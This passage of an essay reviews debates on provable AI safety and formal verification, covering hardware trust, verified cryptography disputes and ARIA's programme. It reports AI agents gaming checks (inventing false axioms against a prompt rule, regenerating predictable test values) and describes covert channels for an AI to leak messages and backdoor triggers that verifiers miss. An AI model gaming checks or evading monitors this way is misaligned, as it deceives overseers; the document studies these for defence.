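where m is the mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting position. The first term can't be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight moves. A commenter replied that such neat simplifications are very unlikely to exist for complex cognitive systems built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that intelligent behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but said that people could still constrain it and prove that the constraints held.

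Another commenter objected that nobody can calculate everyday phenomena directly from the Standard Model. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors, and often choose them based on measurements. Even a commenter who defended Omohundro's view of physics said they probably agreed with this critic about formal verification. The objection is a good one, because the engineers could not work out from complete fundamental laws alone how fast their cabinet can heat up. That depends on the particular equipment inside it.

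Omohundro himself uses the Rowhammer attack to show how a useful model can fail. Programmers normally treat computer memory as a store of ones and zeros, but a Rowhammer program repeatedly accesses certain memory cells until the electrical disturbance changes the contents of nearby cells. Attackers have used this to extract cryptographic keys. A proof that ignored the electrical layer would miss the attack. He proposes modeling that layer too, and having AI rewrite programs so that they provably avoid the dangerous access patterns. He says weak models are often enough against a typical human attacker, but a powerful AI would search them for weaknesses.

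The same problem arises with bridges. Omohundro argued that existing design rules produce bridges that last, and that a formal proof would let anyone check that a design follows them. A commenter answered that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that satisfied every rule and still failed. The safety record of bridges is therefore weak evidence about designs from a hostile AI. Omohundro wants the models to include hostile acts, such as tampering with the manufacture of steel beams, but the modelers would have to anticipate those acts.

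A supporter of proof-carrying code said that it may be feasible to prove that a program behaves as intended, but much harder to prove that it can't harm other systems. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown fault in a distant database. Omohundro says he focuses on making infrastructure safe against AI attacks. That avoids having to predict everything an attacker might do elsewhere, but it protects only systems that people have rebuilt with the necessary proofs.

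### Whether sound models can be informative

The critic Zac Hatfield-Dodds has a background in the subject. He maintains Hypothesis, a Python testing tool used by about a million developers, and says he likes formal verification. In a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argued that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers worked directly on threat modelling, asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't cause harm. He said that proving DNA is safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

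Hatfield-Dodds also objects that AI models with billions of parameters are far too large to verify. Ammann largely agrees, but the objection doesn't apply to the main proposal, because GS AI can verify an AI's outputs instead.

Hatfield-Dodds raised a more serious objection in a comment on Ammann's reply, calling it "risible" to claim that "non-vacuous sound (over)approximations are feasible". Anyone can write a vacuous sound model by allowing anything at all to happen, but nobody can prove a system safe with it. A useful model must exclude some possibilities, and each exclusion could be a mistake.

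Taken literally, the comment is too strong, because the ACAS X proof uses an informative model of aircraft motion and people can test its assumptions. But nobody had shown the same for the gravest AI threats, and Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair, since the GS AI paper was less than a year old and its supporters had not promised major results by then.

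Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but the urgent need for guarantees on current or near-future AI when arguing that they are important. He acknowledged that different people often make the two arguments, but Ammann makes both in one post. She aims to contain AI that might manipulate people or copy itself out of a laboratory, and she names electricity grids and supply chains among the best uses. She connects the two by arguing that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a rogue AI could do. That is a good reason to build such infrastructure, but it would offer more limited protection than a guarantee about the AI's own behaviour.

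Dickson was less convincing about monitors. He thought they were an excellent idea, but entirely pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This is true only if the guarantee is unconditional. If a guarantee holds only while the model is right, it makes sense to keep checking the model.

### Human minds

A model can allow for every path a pedestrian might take because people have a maximum running speed. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could construct a similar bound for human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message shorter than some number of bits can seriously harm a person's mind.

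One commenter suggested limiting how many times people use the system, building on Ammann's defence against hidden messages. If a proof shows that an answer is correct and that no other correct answer exists, the AI can choose only whether to give it. Each answer or refusal then conveys at most one bit of the AI's choosing, so limiting the uses limits how much it can communicate this way. But nobody knows how many uses are safe, and twenty such choices allow about a million different messages. The commenter added that an AI might leak more information through the time or energy it takes to answer.

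Many useful tasks also have more than one acceptable answer, so Ammann would allow a looser rule that limits how much information the AI's choice can carry. For example, a choice among 1,024 acceptable designs carries up to ten bits. Either rule restricts only what the AI can choose to convey, so a correct answer might still be dangerous.

Ammann says that GS AI isn't a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. She also considers GS AI a poor fit for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their differences average out over a large group. She and Dickson therefore agree about his example of a chatbot that provably never misinforms anyone.

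## What AI can prove, model and check

In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would help find proofs, but he expected it to help little with specifications and models before superintelligence. AI has since become very good at proofs. How much it helps with specifications and models depends largely on whether they describe software or something physical.

### Finding proofs

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, announced 722 papers of results by an internal model. About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In December, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the sphere's standard smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré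 claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one particular space is a counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI's six papers on the disproof also contain broader results that the Lean proof doesn't cover, including that there are infinitely many such spaces.

Readers therefore need to know exactly which statement Lean has checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a misstated Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. Lean's usual type for whole numbers includes zero, so someone who forgets to exclude it has written a false statement, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of that version, but it would accept a proof of a misstatement that happened to be true.

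Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, and the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions. These examples are all from pure mathematics, where nobody has to describe a physical system.

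AI can also prove that widely used software is correct. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the code of a library that the messaging app Signal uses, contracts stating what the library's main functions must do, and a collection of trusted mathematical facts. The agent wrote the intermediate specifications and all the remaining proofs in 11.4 hours, for $467. The library's developers had reported that their own verification took three people five months. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because the agent started with the contracts and the trusted facts, but the saving is still very large.

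An earlier version of the system reported success on 97.1% of the library's proof obligations. The team checked by hand and found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, and all but one of those axioms were false for some inputs. The prompt had forbidden new axioms, but nothing enforced the rule. In fresh sessions, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45. The team also added automatic checks that reject invented axioms.

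AI can still fail on larger projects. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write and verify 43 software projects with a total of 2,705 specifications. The best agent completed 27 of the projects, and ten were not completed by any agent. But verification now takes much less work, and AI can also reduce the number of tools people have to trust. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified checkers for the answers of automated solvers, so that a bug in a solver could no longer produce a false proof. The paper concludes that "the specifications are where human attention now belongs."

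### Saying what to prove

A proof can't reveal an error that the specification and the code share, or one in something the specification doesn't cover. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes such failures in security software that AI agents wrote and verified. One encoder worked for only one of the settings it was meant to support, and a cryptographic key derivation with a transposed step passed every required proof.

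AI can help with specifications. In the work by Sun and colleagues, people fixed the top-level contracts, so the agent could safely write the intermediate specifications. If one was too weak, the proof of the contract would fail. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. These methods find contradictions and unmet specifications, but they can't find a requirement that nobody thought to write down.

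Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, found such an omission when an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The agent made it six times faster, and the result passed every correctness test. But the test values were predictable, so the agent's program generated them again on request instead of storing them, which the written requirements did not rule out. A formal proof does not close either of the two gaps the team distinguishes. The missing requirement was a "requirement gap", between the written requirements and what people want, and the predictable test values were a "model gap", between the assumed conditions and the real ones.

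A program's effects on other systems are harder to specify. A commenter on Dickson's essay gave the example of a program that sends requests to a distant database. A programmer can add contracts to each part of the program and combine them into a proof that the whole does what it should, but that proof doesn't rule out the requests triggering an undiscovered bug in the database.

To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might reach, including its unknown bugs. The specification could instead forbid the program to affect anything, but then the program would be useless. The commenter added that this is the easy case, because software behaves in exact and repeatable ways. Proving that a piece of DNA does no indirect harm poses the same problem in biology, where nobody has a full description of how the systems work.

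This difficulty is avoidable for software. The owner of the database could prove that no series of requests makes it fail in a specified way, using only the database's code and a description of the machine it runs on. This is essentially Omohundro's plan to make infrastructure safe against attack, and it is much more realistic than it was in 2024 because AI can now produce proofs cheaply. The same plan won't protect people from a biological virus, because nobody can rewrite the human body to make it easier to verify.

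### Labour and measurement

Dickson argued that AI at the level of a human expert would add little to modelling, because human experts had already spent millions of hours on it without getting close. Suppose the total was ten million. A million AI workers, each as productive as one expert, could supply the same labour in

10,000,000 person-hours ÷ 1,000,000 workers = 10 hours.

In practice the work would take longer, because some tasks depend on the results of others. But even if it took a hundred times as long, it would take only six weeks. A shortage of expert labour is therefore a weak reason to expect slow progress.

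His argument is much stronger when applied to measurement. A million AI workers can't make cells divide faster or find out this week what an infection does to people over five years. They also can't use existing data to work out a fact that nobody has measured. They could design better experiments, run many at once and get more out of old results, so AI should speed up biology too, but the speed of lab work and patient studies would limit how much. Krentsel and colleagues expect a similar limit even in software, where they think the main bottlenecks will be human judgment about requirements and realistic tests, which are often expensive, as code becomes easy to write.

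In his fourth challenge, Dickson expected that major help from AI would have to wait for superintelligence. That already looks wrong for attacks on software, where AI can do months of verification work in hours. The proofs of 2026 provide little evidence either way about threats that work through human bodies or minds, because proving was never the main difficulty there.

### When the proof and the system differ

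In his fifth challenge, Dickson worried about hidden wires and manufacturing defects. A proof can also fail to match a system for more ordinary reasons, such as how a computer rounds numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) demonstrated this with neural networks in *No Soundness in the Real World*.

A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and a computer stores each number with limited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic,

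2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0,

because the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back down to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic, the answer is 1. The order matters too, since even a 32-bit computer gets 1 if it subtracts before it adds the 1. Verifiers for neural networks usually prove facts about the exact mathematical function, so they can miss behaviour that depends on how a particular machine does the sums.

The team added small detectors, based on sums like this one, to a network that recognises handwritten digits. One detector responded to precision and three to the order of addition. When a detector found the chosen conditions, the network switched to wrong answers, and its accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. The team then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on the altered networks.

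| What triggers the wrong answers | Where the trigger worked | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number precision | In the chosen precision, 32-bit or 64-bit | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 computing set-ups | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With the easiest order trigger, the same software on the same type of processor gave wrong answers when it handled images one at a time but right answers in groups of ten. The hardest order trigger never went off in the eight set-ups, so it shows a gap in the guarantee but not a working attack. The precision result is the most worrying, because the trigger worked in practice and every verifier missed it.

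An attacker would need to tamper with the network and know where it will run. Szász and colleagues also say that a verifier can be sound if the deployed computer always adds in the same order and the verifier exactly matches its order, precision and rounding. Many modern systems don't add in a fixed order, and they think covering every possible order would take a great deal of computation. GS AI avoids much of this problem when it checks an AI's outputs instead of the network, but not when the proof is about a neural network that directly controls a machine.

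A 2026 dispute over cryptographic software was about which parts anyone had verified. Cryspen develops formally verified cryptography, including the libcrux library. On 5 February, the consultancy Symbolic Software published five new vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. In one, a counter could pass its maximum and return to zero, causing the software to reuse a number that must be unique for each message. With some ciphers, an attacker could then read the encrypted text.

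Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied for Cryspen that bugs in verified libraries tend to appear in the unverified parts, such as code that adapts the library to a particular processor. He said nobody had yet found a bug in Cryspen's verified code. He also stressed that libcrux was young and only partly verified, and that users still had to trust the compiler and the verification tools.

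In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported three errors, all in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a method of exchanging encryption keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. A rounding constant was wrong, so in one setting the specification turned 0 into 832 where the official standard requires 0. The encryption specification omitted a step. A statement in one of the proofs wrongly implied that numbers between 0 and 4,095 were always 0 or 1.

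The program that users run had the right constant and included the missing step. Checking the proofs would have exposed the errors, but Symbolic Software reported that Cryspen's default settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, and that Cryspen's documentation listed the work as complete. Bhargavan had written that all the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts a change, but Symbolic Software found no automated run that fully checked the proof with the false statement.

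In March, Symbolic Software (2026) reported five more bugs in related Cryspen projects, including one that made a function reject 75% of valid signatures. The June revision of *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), the consultancy's paper on the affair, discusses thirteen vulnerabilities. Nine were in unverified code, as Bhargavan's account would predict, and four were in verified specifications and proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but says the two projects differ greatly in how well they document and check their proofs.

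Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument, since one sells verified software and the other sells audits. Bhargavan has a defence on the three errors, because they were not in the code that runs. But an unchecked proof offers no protection, and Symbolic Software was right to object if the documentation called it complete. The dispute shows that customers need to ask which parts a proof covers and whether a computer has checked it, though it doesn't show that a properly checked proof was invalid. For software, these questions are fairly easy to answer, because anyone with the files can run the checker again.

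### Machines that identify themselves

A buyer can't run a proof checker on the wiring of a DNA synthesiser. Defenders of formal verification respond by proposing hardware that identifies itself cryptographically and resists tampering. A comment on Dickson's essay quotes a proposal for hardware with sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's private keys.

A chip of this kind would use its private key to sign a statement identifying the program it is running. Anyone with the matching public key could check the signature, even over the internet. Opening the chip to change it would erase the key, so the chip could no longer produce valid signatures. The user of an online chatbot could therefore confirm that the answers came from the program named in a proof, which Dickson said was impossible.

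The signature proves only that somebody used the key. To conclude that the right program is running, the user must also trust that the manufacturer built the chip as designed, kept no copy of the key and included sensors for every practical kind of tampering. The last assumption depends on a physical model of what attackers can do, so part of the fifth challenge raises the first one again. Another commenter pointed out that customers already buy secure enclaves (protected areas of a processor), which are not provably secure but are probably good enough when a truly determined attacker is unlikely. A hostile state or a powerful AI would be such an attacker.

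With tamper-resistant hardware, closer inspection of factories and designs could therefore replace much of the continuous inspection that Dickson thought necessary. That would be a large practical gain, but still well short of "minimal trust". ARIA regards the problem as unsolved. Ammann's revised thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme, published in May 2026, includes among its open challenges how to give outsiders good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question and not another.

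### ARIA changes course

The original programme had set aside £18 million for a team to develop specialised AI that could build models and proofs for its gatekeeper. ARIA called off the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. He had already told colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody.

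ARIA cancelled that technical area and moved the money to open-source tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple later became an adviser, and Ammann succeeded him as programme director. In her thesis, she repeats the point about faster progress and adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore focuses more on making society resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

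ARIA cancelled the work mainly because AI was advancing too quickly for a specialised effort to be worthwhile. That reason was not a concession to Dickson, and it even counts against his fourth challenge. But the programme now begins with software, where Dickson always expected verification to be useful. Ammann says it starts there because the need is urgent, as AI is getting better at cyberattacks, and because earlier projects had shown that verified software could withstand expert attackers. In one of those projects, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, verified components protected systems that included a manned helicopter.

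Ammann's list of possible uses still includes physical applications, such as electricity grids, water treatment, medical devices, aircraft and robots that work around people. For some of these, she describes the combination of a main controller, a monitor and a backup that she defended in 2025. The list also includes epidemiology and climate models, but she suggests that the aim there may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. It does not mention screening DNA orders.
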